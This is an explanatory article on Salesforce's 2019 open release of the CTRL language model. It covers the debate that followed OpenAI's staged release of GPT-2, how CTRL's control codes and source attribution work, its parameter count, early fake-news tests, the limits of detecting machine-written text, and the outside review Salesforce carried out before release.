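# Salesforce's Full Release of the CTRL Language Model in 2019

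## Background: OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

CTRL is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Salesforce Research, part of the business-software company Salesforce, published it on 11 September 2019 and let anyone download the full trained model, which has 1.63 billion parameters. Sharing trained models was ordinary practice in the field. OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, was the exception that year. It had built a similar, slightly smaller model called GPT-2 and was releasing it in stages, starting with the smallest version, because it feared that people would misuse the largest. OpenAI still had not released the largest version when CTRL came out, and researchers had been arguing since February about whether it should.

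### Language models, weights and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict the next word of a text. To write, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text so far and predicts again. During training, a computer compares the model's predictions with the actual next words in existing text and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the predictions. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its post announcing the model. OpenAI chose pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, if the link had earned at least three points from other users.

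Someone who has the weights of such a pretrained model can also fine-tune it, which means changing what it does by training it a little further on a smaller set of text. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), all at Salesforce, describe one common method in *Pretrained AI Models*. The early layers of the network capture general features of the data and the last layers capture the particular task, so a user can freeze the early layers and retrain only the last few, at a small fraction of the original cost. The maker of Deep TabNine, a tool that completes lines of code, built it by fine-tuning a small GPT-2 on public code from GitHub. OpenAI gave a less welcome example, in which GPT-2 was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews and could then write reviews for a given star rating and product category. Varshney and colleagues point out that putting nuclear technology to a new use requires large, expensive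 facilities, while fine-tuning does not, and that the producer cannot control how users adapt the model.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights avoids the work of reproducing it from a research paper, which involves collecting the text, paying for the machines and getting the training to work. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI group fast.ai, estimated what the training would cost in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), posted the day after OpenAI's announcement. He calculated that ten rented servers with eight graphics processors each could train the full model in a month for around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000.

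Publishing weights also cannot be undone. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, explain that anyone who has stored a copy can keep using it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make users install a corrected version, whereas a company that runs the model on its own servers can update it for everyone. A paper cannot be recalled either, but its readers would still have to train the model themselves, which is expensive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the irreversible spread of risk as a reason to test for worst-case misuse before any release of weights.

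### From February to August 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It was a scaled-up version of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and trained on more than ten times the data. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely candidates left for the next word) from 99 to 8.6. People score 1 or 2. GPT-2 could sometimes continue an opening coherently for a page or more. OpenAI judged about half the samples reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and acknowledged errors such as passages about fires burning under water.

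OpenAI released a technical paper, code for generating text, and the weights of the smallest version with the announcement. It withheld the larger weights, the dataset and the training code. It warned that the model could be used to automate, in bulk, misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing messages. It also listed uses it hoped for, including writing assistants and better translation. Its researchers called the decision an experiment and wrote that they were "not sure that it is the right decision today". They knew that others could reproduce the work, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time for discussion. They promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but set no timetable for releasing the larger versions.

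OpenAI gave something like a timetable in May, when it updated the same post, released the second-smallest version and adopted the term "staged release", meaning the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to look at the effects. It also shared the two larger versions privately with selected partners in AI and security research. OpenAI said it had considered, among other things, how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, and what uses had turned up so far. It thought a model of the size it was now releasing was already well within the reach of many groups.

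On 20 August OpenAI released a third version, half the size of the full model.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | Size in early reports | Share of full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 117 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | 50% |
| Still unreleased | 1,558 million | 1.5 billion | 100% |

The two sets of sizes refer to the same models. OpenAI initially miscounted the parameters, as it explained in the notes to its published code, and articles from spring 2019 use the old figures.

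When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in August, it also shared findings from its research partners. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples to imitate a disinformation campaign, so the 72% figure reflects the model's output after human selection. Three more partners were studying extremist misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). This is mildly reassuring about the smaller models, though a careful propagandist would be hard to detect. OpenAI planned to release the full model "in a few months" unless a partner's results or misuse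 of the 774-million version changed its mind, and it released the model in November.

### The case for delay

OpenAI staged the release mainly to gain time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its August report, describes staged release as a way to study risks and benefits between the release of one model size and the next. Howard, who never decided whether OpenAI was right, thought the delay would provide at least a couple of months. He compared releasing the model without a delay to a "zero-day" in computer security, an attack through a flaw that nobody has had a chance to fix. Security researchers who find a flaw normally warn the software's maker before they publish. This custom is known as responsible disclosure, and OpenAI had borrowed the phrase for its own experiment.

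In March the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, held a dinner with OpenAI where guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company that had a risky result to publish. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that a review could probably only delay publication, because other laboratories would reach the same result. The delay would help only if someone used it, so the useful questions were how long defences take to build and whether a few central actors could put them in place if warned in advance. A survey of 20 researchers afterwards found no agreement. Some wanted openness in almost all cases, some wanted review before publication, and some preferred sharing within trusted groups.

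The fullest account of the risks was *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), an essay by Stanford student Eric Zelikman in the online magazine The Gradient. He worried most about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. When someone flooded the US communications regulator with bogus comments against net neutrality, the fakes were easy to spot because nearly all of them followed the same template. GPT-2 could write endless short comments that all differed. Its lapses in logic would hardly matter in such comments, or in fake news, which in his view never needed to be consistent.

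Zelikman expected a copy of the model to be online within months, and he acknowledged that the governments and large corporations with most to gain from it could pay for their own. His remaining argument was mostly that GPT-2 was a fairly harmless example on which researchers and lawmakers could work out rules before a dangerous model appeared. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, made a similar argument to MIT Technology Review, saying that the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was producing one. In the same article, Peter Eckersley, director of research at PAI, which counts OpenAI as a member, called the staged release "a useful experiment" because the debate had shown how many details there are to get right in a publication decision. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip maker Nvidia who had no such tie to OpenAI, did not think the staging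 had achieved much for a model so easy to replicate, but she thought it might show later projects that there was an option between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

An argument from precedent is hard to test within six months. OpenAI's later conduct is odd evidence for it. Bengio and colleagues record that after GPT-2, OpenAI did not release the weights of another language model until August 2025, so for most of that time it did not face the question of how to stage such a release.

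### The case against

Zelikman was answering *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an essay by Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient. Zhang divides dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as the atom bomb, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that it could be done. Knowing about Photoshop protects people from faked pictures, while knowing about the bomb doesn't protect anyone from fallout, so Zhang argues that the way to disarm a deceptive technology is to make it as familiar as possible.

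Zelikman replied that pictures mostly support what someone has said or written, whereas people rely on language to tell each other things in the first place. If the public learned to distrust online text as it distrusts photographs, online conversation would lose much of its purpose. Another gap in Zhang's argument is that familiarity does not obviously require releasing the weights, since OpenAI's announcement and samples had already drawn heavy press coverage. Zhang answered that research posts reach specialists, while the tools and artworks that outsiders build on open models reach everyone else.

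Zhang also doubted that the model was good enough to abuse. In OpenAI's showcase story about unicorns, the animals have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, held a similar view at first. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) report in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that he criticised OpenAI's delay on the ground that such models were not dangerous. The Cornell figures are evidence against this view, at least when a person chooses the output. Zhang's position was milder than the title of his piece, since he accepted a short delay for the riskier deceptive technologies and asked OpenAI to commit to a date.

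Howard and Vanya Cohen also argued that withholding the model hurt defenders. Howard expected the worst abuse to come from a foreign power that could easily spend $100,000. He saw no practical defence except to use the same tools to spot and answer the propaganda, which small groups could not do without the weights. Cohen, who had helped build and publish a copy of GPT-2 by the end of August, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best detectors of their own output. OpenAI had shared the full model with only four partners.

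OpenAI reported in August that automatic detectors reached an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, and that a working system would need 99.9% or better. If it erred equally often on human and machine text, a detector with 95% accuracy would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts. Fine-tuning the model made detection harder. Shevlane and Dafoe trace the argument that wider access helps defenders to computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps because programmers can write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. They see no reason to assume that AI research works the same way, and in 2019 nobody had a comparable fix for fake text.

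Many critics thought that OpenAI wanted attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, was among those who called the affair a publicity stunt. The charge is difficult to settle because it concerns motive. Lawfare, a website on law and security, recorded suggestions that the laboratory rename itself "ClosedAI". Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology and security, found that many machine-learning researchers were hostile, while people in AI policy were largely pleased. Howard thought the academics who saw nothing special in GPT-2 had missed the point, since every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by it.

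Even OpenAI's defenders granted the objection that others could replicate GPT-2. In a live discussion with OpenAI researchers, reported by VentureBeat, Nvidia's director of machine-learning research, Anima Anandkumar, argued that the published paper already gave capable bad actors what they needed, so the policy mainly hurt students and researchers with little money. Varshney and colleagues added that learning something is possible often spurs imitators more than a detailed description does, and OpenAI had publicized its result. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that withholding a model achieves less if attackers can build it themselves, and they think a laboratory should take this into account. But they don't think it should count the likelihood that another laboratory will publish soon anyway, because every laboratory can say the same. They think each should ask what decision it would want the whole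 field to make.

By August there was some evidence on both claims. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the critics were right about how fast the ability would spread. But the software company Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington were holding back the larger versions of their model, Grover. OpenAI reported that, as of 20 August 2019, nobody had publicly released a language model of 1,558 million parameters.

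## What Salesforce built and what it released

CTRL generates text as GPT-2 does, except that every passage starts with a label, called a control code, for the kind of writing to imitate. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) explain in *CTRL* that people normally steer a language model by writing an opening for it to continue, which guides it only roughly. The five Salesforce researchers, including Varshney and Socher, wanted to give users more explicit control.

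### Control codes

The team collected 180 gigabytes of text and reduced it to 140 by filtering and compressing it. OpenAI had used 40 gigabytes for GPT-2. The text included Wikipedia in four languages, books from Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news articles, posts from 45 subreddits (Reddit discussion groups), and translated documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations. It also included a version of OpenWebText, an open recreation of the web page collection that OpenAI had built for GPT-2 but not released.

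Before training, the team cut the training text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and put the code for the source at the start of each sequence. A sequence of Amazon reviews starts with Reviews, and one from r/nosleep, a subreddit for scary stories, starts with Horror. Even a sequence from the middle of a book starts with its code, so the model always has the code available when it predicts a token.

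In mathematical terms, an ordinary language model learns p(x), the probability of a text x. It builds this up from the probability of each token given the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

CTRL learns p(x | c), the probability of the text given a control code c, so the code appears in every factor:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

CTRL is otherwise trained like other language models. Because even the first token depends on the control code, a user can enter a code without any opening words and get text of the kind it specifies.

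Keskar and colleagues gave the model the same two words, "A knife", under different codes. Under Reviews, the output began "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0 and a description of a husband who cuts up his own meat. Under Horror, the output described a scream, a spider digging into a woman's foot, and the spider's burning tears.

Some codes take a second label. For example, the Reviews code followed by a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case, and with a rating of 5.0 it produced praise for a hair product. CTRL could do this as downloaded, whereas GPT-2 had needed fine-tuning. Other codes make the model answer questions or translate.

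The most flexible code is Links. In the OpenWebText part of the data, each document starts with the address of the web page it came from, and CTRL learned how the parts of an address relate to the article below it. A user can therefore steer the text by inventing an address. Keskar and colleagues used a CNN address with a date in September 2007 and the headline "us-president-meets-british-pm", and CTRL generated a report of George W. Bush meeting Tony Blair in London. Changing the year to 2014 produced a report about Obama and Cameron, and 2018 produced one about Trump and May. The first report contains a typical error, since Blair had left office in June 2007 and CTRL had learned only roughly which names go with which period. The website in the address also affects the output. The headline "star-spotted" produced a story about astronomy with a CNN address and one about the actress Winona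 Ryder with the address of an entertainment site.

The team picked all of these examples. Keskar and colleagues don't measure how often a code produces the intended kind of text, and they report no reader ratings, so the paper shows that the control is possible but not how reliable it is.

The researchers also changed how the model chooses each word. Normally a program picks at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much it favours the most likely words. This can cause factual errors. Asked for the capital of Australia, a good model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne and Sydney, so the program will occasionally pick a wrong answer. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely word, which avoids this problem but tends to make the text repetitive. The researchers kept the temperature close to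 0 and divided the score of any token already used by about 1.2 to discourage repetition.

### Source attribution

The codes also allow CTRL to work backwards, from a text to the sources in its training data that best fit it. Keskar and colleagues call this source attribution. It relies on Bayes' rule:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c)

The left side is the probability of a code given the text, and ∝ means "is proportional to". CTRL computes p(x | c) by scoring the text once under each code. The prior, p(c), is how probable each code is before anyone looks at the text. The team first based the prior on how much training text each source had contributed, but found that this favoured the big sources too heavily. They switched to a uniform prior, which treats all codes as equally probable, so the ranking depends only on how well each code predicts the text.

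In the README, the page of instructions that accompanies the code, Keskar and colleagues give the results for "I love God". The perplexity is 55.7 under Christianity, 116.8 under Atheism and 133.6 under Confessions. Lower perplexity means a better fit, and for a text of n tokens the probability is the perplexity raised to the power −n. The README doesn't give the number of tokens. Assuming that CTRL scores three, one for each word, the text has a probability of about 1 in 172,000 under Christianity and 1 in 1.6 million under Atheism. The likelihood ratio is

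(116.8 / 55.7)³ ≈ 9

With a uniform prior, the odds are therefore about nine to one for Christianity over Atheism. They would be only about four to one if CTRL scored two tokens. The odds also depend on the prior. If r/atheism had supplied ten times as much training text as r/christianity, a prior based on the quantity of text would have put Atheism slightly ahead.

Source attribution is sensitive to small changes in the text. For "Global warming is a lie." with a full stop, the top three sources are r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science. Without the full stop, a subreddit for simple explanations comes first and r/conspiracy drops out of the top three. The same subreddit comes first for "Global warming is a real phenomenon", again without a full stop. People tend to make opposing claims in the same places, so contradictory statements often get the same sources. Keskar and colleagues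 warn that source attribution doesn't measure whether a statement is true and shouldn't be used to judge that.

Salesforce's announcement, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, repeats the warning about truth but goes further, claiming that the method can identify the data most likely to have influenced the model when it generates a text. The formula supports a weaker claim, because it compares how well a few dozen labels predict a text and doesn't trace the text to any document in the training data. It also always ranks some source first, even for a text unlike anything in that data.

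### The claim to be the largest

Keskar and colleagues called CTRL the largest language model publicly released at the time, as did the announcement. This appears to be correct by total parameter count, although the margin was small and came from CTRL's unusually large vocabulary.

Most of the parameters in a model like this are in its vocabulary table and its layers. The table holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the length of that list is the model's width. The layers process each token using the ones before it. Each layer has four square grids of numbers, as wide as the model, that relate the tokens to one another, and two more grids that expand each token's list to a larger inner width and shrink it again. For width d and inner width f, a layer therefore has about 4d² + 2df parameters. With CTRL's dimensions, that is 27.5 million per layer, or 1.32 billion for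 its 48 layers.

The same calculation works for GPT-2. OpenAI's technical paper *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) lists 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257 for the largest version. GPT-2 largely kept the design of the earlier GPT, in which the inner width is four times the width. Hugging Face's *CTRL* documentation gives that model's exact vocabulary size.

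| | CTRL | Largest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 48 |
| Width | 1,280 | 1,600 |
| Inner width | 8,192 | 6,400 |
| Vocabulary | 246,534 | 50,257 |
| Parameters in the vocabulary table | 0.316 billion | 0.080 billion |
| Parameters in the layers | 1.321 billion | 1.475 billion |
| Sum | 1.637 billion | 1.555 billion |

The sums leave out some small items but come close to the published totals of 1.63 and 1.558 billion parameters. The download size also supports the figure for CTRL. Salesforce's *ctrl* page on the hosting site Hugging Face lists a 6.55-gigabyte weights file, or about 1.64 billion parameters at the usual four bytes each.

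CTRL is about 5% larger than the full GPT-2, although its layers are about 10% smaller. Almost a fifth of its parameters are in the vocabulary table. The large vocabulary contains most common words whole, so the model needs fewer steps to write a given text. Total parameter count is a poor guide to which model wrote better. CTRL had more training text, and Keskar and colleagues give no scores on the standard tests that OpenAI used for GPT-2, so their paper doesn't show which one did.

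The full GPT-2 was not public when CTRL came out, so CTRL's closest rival was a replication of it from Brown University, *OpenGPT-2*, with 1.5 billion parameters. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put its weights online in late August, after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and almost three weeks before CTRL came out. They used GPT-2's published vocabulary, so OpenGPT-2 probably also had more parameters in its layers than CTRL.

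Other candidates were smaller or not fully public. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, released a model slightly larger than OpenAI's second-smallest (*Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, 2019). He planned to publish a full-sized one too, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Until 17 September, six days after CTRL's release, the largest version of Grover, also about 1.5 billion parameters, was available only to researchers who filled in a form (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, *Grover*, 2019). Nvidia had trained Megatron, a much larger model with 8.3 billion parameters, and published the code, but it does not appear to have published weights for a model of that size.

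### The contents of the release

On the first day, Salesforce published two full-sized models of the same design, one trained on sequences of 256 tokens and the other on sequences of 512. Keskar and colleagues recommended the first unless a user had a strong reason to prefer the second. Salesforce released the models with a program for generating text and another for source attribution. It used BSD-3, a standard open-source licence that lets people use and change the code freely, and added a code of conduct with no legal force.

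The team kept adding to the release over the following months.

| Date | What Salesforce added |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2019 | Two full-sized models, with code for generation and source attribution |
| 19 September | A version of the code that needs less memory |
| 23 September | Experimental support for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library |
| 25 September | Code for fine-tuning, and a smaller model with 36 layers |
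| 21 October | Support in Transformers, Hugging Face's library of language models |
| 20 April 2020 | A model card, a short document describing the model for its users |

Several of these additions made CTRL easier to use. The original model was too big for the memory of many common graphics processors, so the version of 19 September stored some of the weights at lower precision. Salesforce released a fine-tuning program on 25 September, though people with the weights could already have written their own. In contrast to OpenAI's staged release, Salesforce published the smaller, 36-layer model two weeks after the full one. Keskar and colleagues described the smaller model's writing as "markedly worse" but still quite coherent.

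Salesforce withheld the training data. It promised tips and scripts for collecting similar text, and the paper lists each source with its control code. Many of the sources are public collections that other researchers had assembled, so a determined group could have built a close approximation of the original. Outsiders can run and fine-tune the model without the data, but they need it to find out exactly what text the model was trained on, for instance to check whether a passage in its output was copied.

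Salesforce later also released a program for detecting machine-written text. *A Language Detector for Identifying Machine-Generated Text* is undated but cites work from 2020. The company trained the detector on 250,000 documents by people and 250,000 by a language model. A detector trained on output from GPT-2, the other well-known model of the time, worked fairly well on CTRL's output, but one trained on CTRL's output worked poorly on GPT-2's. Accuracy fell on short texts and on text from fine-tuned models, where it ranged from about 81% to 99.9%. These results partly support the argument that open weights help defenders, because researchers could use CTRL to build a detector for its output. Training on the output of several models helped, which is a reason for defenders to want access to more than one.

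### An early test with fake news

At the end of September 2019, Max Woolf, a data scientist who publishes on his site minimaxir, tested CTRL for the misuse that had worried OpenAI most. He gave it URLs of articles that didn't exist to see whether it would write convincing news stories. He used the full model with its default settings, including a temperature of 0, and his only edit was to cut off each output where the story seemed to end.

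Woolf's first web address imitated The Washington Post and contained the words "trump-likes-fortnite". CTRL wrote a short report in which Trump plays the video game Fortnite on his phone during a meeting with congressional leaders, with invented quotations from Trump, the congressman Steve Scalise and a White House official. Woolf then changed "likes" to "despises". In the new report, Trump is at first excited about the game, then complains that it isn't challenging enough and isn't as good as Candy Crush.

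Three more addresses produced stories that Apple had filed for bankruptcy, that MIT had proved P equals NP (an open problem in computer science), and that the TV series Firefly was coming back. Woolf noted the factual errors. In the Apple story, Beats had gone public as a separate company, and he thought the bankruptcy court was in the wrong state. The Firefly story placed another network's executive at Fox and quoted someone called Feige without introducing him. It also had the series starting over 20 years earlier, but Firefly first aired in 2002. Woolf didn't list that error. The P equals NP story was the weakest. It credited the proof to the University of Massachusetts in one sentence and to MIT in the next, and its mathematics was nonsense, though Woolf thought only experts would notice.

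He also considered whether CTRL was copying its training data. He searched Google for the story's odd description of a mathematical technique and found no match. He could not check directly without the training data, and a web search for one passage is fairly weak evidence about the other stories.

Once the weights were public, Woolf only had to write a headline in the form of a web address to generate a fake story, with no fine-tuning or example article. His result is more informative than most collections of samples because he set the temperature to 0. At that setting the same address should give the same text every time, so he could not have rerun it until a good story came out. He could have tried other addresses, though, and he doesn't mention how many he tried.

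Woolf's test doesn't measure how many people would believe the stories. He chose and judged the five examples himself, whereas the Cornell study of GPT-2 had a group of readers compare generated stories with real articles. He also didn't give GPT-2 the same headlines, so his examples don't establish that control codes made CTRL more dangerous than the models already available.

Woolf thought the main problem was distribution rather than the text, because social media companies reward fake news and fail to punish the people who repeatedly spread it. He argued that readers who know from the headline that a story is fake will find it unconvincing, but might well believe it if a respected source shared it. This is plausible for news stories, which do little harm until someone with an audience shares them. It applies less well to the fake public comments that Zelikman feared, which go straight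 to a government agency and need no audience. An easy way to generate varied text would remove one of the main obstacles to faking them.

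## Why Salesforce released it in full, and the review it carried out

Salesforce gave two main reasons for releasing CTRL in full: scientists should normally publish complete results, and researchers need access to text generators to defend against misuse of these systems. It acknowledged that people could misuse the model. Before the release, it consulted outsiders and held an exercise to imagine harmful uses. It published a code of conduct with the model and asked users to report how they used it.

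### The stated reasons

Keskar and colleagues give the first reason in their paper's ethics section, "CTRL-ALT-DEL". They call openness and replicability "central aspects of the scientific ethos", which at first glance suggest releasing everything. The weights matter for replicability because few outsiders could have repeated the training, which took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised AI processors. Anyone with the weights could rerun the paper's examples, but not the training, because Salesforce did not release the training data.

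A serious enough risk can outweigh a presumption in favour of openness. Keskar and colleagues accept that people can use research to do harm, and then describe the precautions they took. They don't compare CTRL's likely benefits with its likely harms, or describe a risk that would have led them to withhold it.

Salesforce gave the second reason in its announcement. It warned that generated text could influence economic, political and social decisions, and that falsely attributed text could harm people and organisations. It wanted "good actors" to have the model so that they could study and guard against such uses, and it compared this to information security, where researchers need access to attack tools. Shevlane and Dafoe attribute this passage to Socher, who had at first denied that such models were dangerous but now argued that the danger was a reason for more openness. He may have had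 good reasons to change his mind, but his second argument, unlike his first, needs evidence that defenders gain more from a release than attackers do.

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to think about that balance. Attackers gain most from a publication if they are skilled enough to use it but not to produce the same thing themselves. For CTRL, that describes spammers and small propaganda outfits with a programmer but no budget for training, rather than a government that could train its own model or a person who can't run a program. Defenders gain if an effective countermeasure exists and is easy to deploy widely. A large social network could install one detector for all its users, but every small website or government agency that takes public comments would need its own.

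Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest that researchers can make a release favour defence by publishing protective tools first. Salesforce released CTRL first, and its detector for the model's output came out in 2020 at the earliest. Leibowicz and colleagues had already cautioned in April 2019 that the comparison with computer security was inexact, because very few software bugs cause a problem as widespread as synthetic media does.

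### How far access helps detection

Some evidence suggested that access to a generator helps defenders. *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, the 2019 paper on Grover, reported that the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself, with 92% accuracy against 73% for the best alternatives. Three of the CTRL researchers, Varshney, Keskar and Socher, then asked how well any detector could do in principle. Their 2020 paper, *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, treats detection as a statistical test of whether a person or a particular model wrote a text.

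They fix the share of human texts that the detector may wrongly flag, and calculate how often the best possible detector would then miss a machine-written text. For a text of n tokens, the miss rate β shrinks roughly as

β ≈ exp(−n × D), where D = H(P,Q) − H(P)

P stands for the probabilities of real human language and Q for those of the model. H(P,Q) is the cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of the model's perplexity on human text. H(P) is the entropy of human language, the logarithm of the lowest perplexity that any model could reach. The formula can therefore be rewritten as

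β ≈ (lowest possible perplexity / model's perplexity)ⁿ

As a model improves, its perplexity approaches the minimum, the fraction approaches 1, and the detector misses more. Suppose, for illustration, that the lowest possible perplexity is 15.

| Model's perplexity | Misses at 20 tokens | Misses at 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3% | about 1 in 3 trillion |
| 16 | 28% | 0.16% |

In this example, a long article remains easy to catch even when the model is very good, but a comment of a sentence or two does not. The fake public comments that Zelikman worried about could therefore be hard to filter.

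Real detectors do much worse than these figures. The calculation treats tokens as independent, which makes the test easier than it is with real text, and the ideal detector has the exact probabilities for both the model and human language. Someone with the weights can compute the model's probabilities, which is a point in favour of release, but nobody has the exact probabilities of human language. The formula also assumes that the program picks words at random according to the model's probabilities. CTRL's recommended settings nearly always take the most likely word, which can leave traces for a detector to find.

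Varshney and colleagues also tried to set a limit on how well the output of future models can be detected, based on how much text the models are trained on. More training text would bring a model closer to human language and so make its output harder to detect. This part of their work depends on a mathematical inequality that they conjecture but don't prove. Researchers still cite the paper, for example in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026).

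These results support giving defenders access to a model, but they don't show that everyone needs it. They also weaken the argument from detection for better models, because even a defender with the weights of a very good model can't reliably recognise its short texts.

### The case against self-regulation

Varshney, Keskar and Socher explained the thinking behind Salesforce's precautions in *Pretrained AI Models*, a paper published in the same month as CTRL. They start from historical work on nuclear physics, genetic engineering and modified flu viruses. Scientists in such fields have often responded to danger by promising to restrain themselves, but the historians David Kaiser and Jonathan Moreno doubt that anyone caught up in exciting work can judge its risks objectively.

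Varshney and colleagues think the problem is worse in AI than it was in genetic engineering, because AI researchers compete on shared tests with public rankings, while genetic engineers were pursuing many different aims. On one such test, a set of language tasks called GLUE, humans had slipped to fourth place by August 2019. Psychologists have found that specific, difficult goals motivate people strongly, and rankings also let researchers compare themselves with rivals. When models master one test, researchers introduce a harder one, such as GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE. Varshney and colleagues describe OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 as a rather limited form of self-regulation, since OpenAI had restricted only the distribution of its results and had not stopped developing such models.

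The next part of the argument is that users adapt technology to new purposes. American farmers used Ford's Model T to run washing machines, saw wood and pump water, and Ford later sold kits for such conversions. People adapt AI models in the same way and far more cheaply. Varshney and colleagues estimate that training GPT-2 cost $250,000, five times Howard's basic figure, while fine-tuning the language model BERT for a question-answering test cost about $3. Within a year of BERT's release, others had adapted it for medicine, scientific writing and patents. Someone had also used pix2pix, a research model for transforming images, to build DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes.

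A developer who considers only the initial release will miss what happens as copies spread and change. Documentation is of limited help, because a description of the original model's behaviour may not be accurate after fine-tuning. Some harms also build up slowly. If a biased hiring model rarely recommends a certain group for promotion, members of that group may stop investing in job training, and the next round of data will make the bias look justified.

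Varshney and colleagues end with four proposals, and the precautions for CTRL follow them closely.

| Problem | Proposal | Step taken for CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Competing developers judge their own work poorly | Give outsiders a say | Review by outside experts |
| Users change what a model does | Developers and users share responsibility | Code of conduct and questions |
| Models spread and change after release | Try to foresee how | Scenario exercise |
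| Nobody can predict every harm | Watch what happens and respond | Monitoring by email and observation |

This is a good argument for outside review, but not for release. If competition clouds a laboratory's judgement about withholding a model, it also clouds its judgement about publishing one, probably more so, since publishing brings credit. Salesforce's boast about CTRL's size is the kind of competitive claim that should make an outsider wary. The DeepNude example is, if anything, a reason for caution before release.

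Varshney and colleagues could fairly reply that their paper explicitly takes no strong position on what developers should do, and is about who should take part in the decision. The CTRL team based the decision itself on the presumption of openness and the security argument. Shared responsibility is also reasonable up to a point, since a person who fine-tunes a model to harass people is plainly to blame for the harassment. But only the developer can decide whether to make the weights public.

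### The outside review and the scenario exercise

Salesforce consulted experts at PAI and external members of its own Ethical Use Advisory Council. Kathy Baxter, who led the company's work on ethical AI, arranged the outside review and helped the team with the ethical questions. Baxter was a user-experience researcher at Salesforce until 2018, when she wrote a job description for a dedicated ethics role and took the job. She later oversaw the ethics of the CTRL detector.

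It is hard to tell how thorough the review was. In the announcement, Salesforce mentions a careful review process and "input" from the outsiders. Keskar and colleagues call PAI's part a "pre-release review", and in its later post about the detector, Salesforce says third parties "evaluated" the model. In the README, Keskar and colleagues mention consulting members of the AI community and considering a preview of PAI's unfinished project on publication norms. None of these accounts covers what the reviewers advised, whether any objected, or whether Salesforce changed anything as a result. There is also no sign that the reviewers could have stopped the release.

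The team answered the charge of self-regulation by saying that PAI's experts drew on norms reflecting a broad set of values, but those norms hardly existed in September 2019. The researchers surveyed after PAI's March dinner were split on what the norms should be, though they agreed that if the field restricted openness, it should use common standards rather than leave each organisation to design its own process. PAI published its recommendations only later, so Salesforce had little choice but to improvise. It deserves some credit for consulting outsiders when no rule required it to.

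Timing may also have limited the review. Many of the dinner guests thought it easier to prevent harm while designing a project than after finishing it, when a laboratory has already spent the money. Keskar and colleagues describe a review before release but don't mention one before training. Salesforce kept up the practice in some form. In a 2020 article about Baxter's work, it reported that Baxter had consulted outside experts on a later project, the AI Economist, and that it encouraged teams to do the same before publishing potentially high-risk research. Since this was only encouraged, the choice remained with the teams, whose judgement was the original worry.

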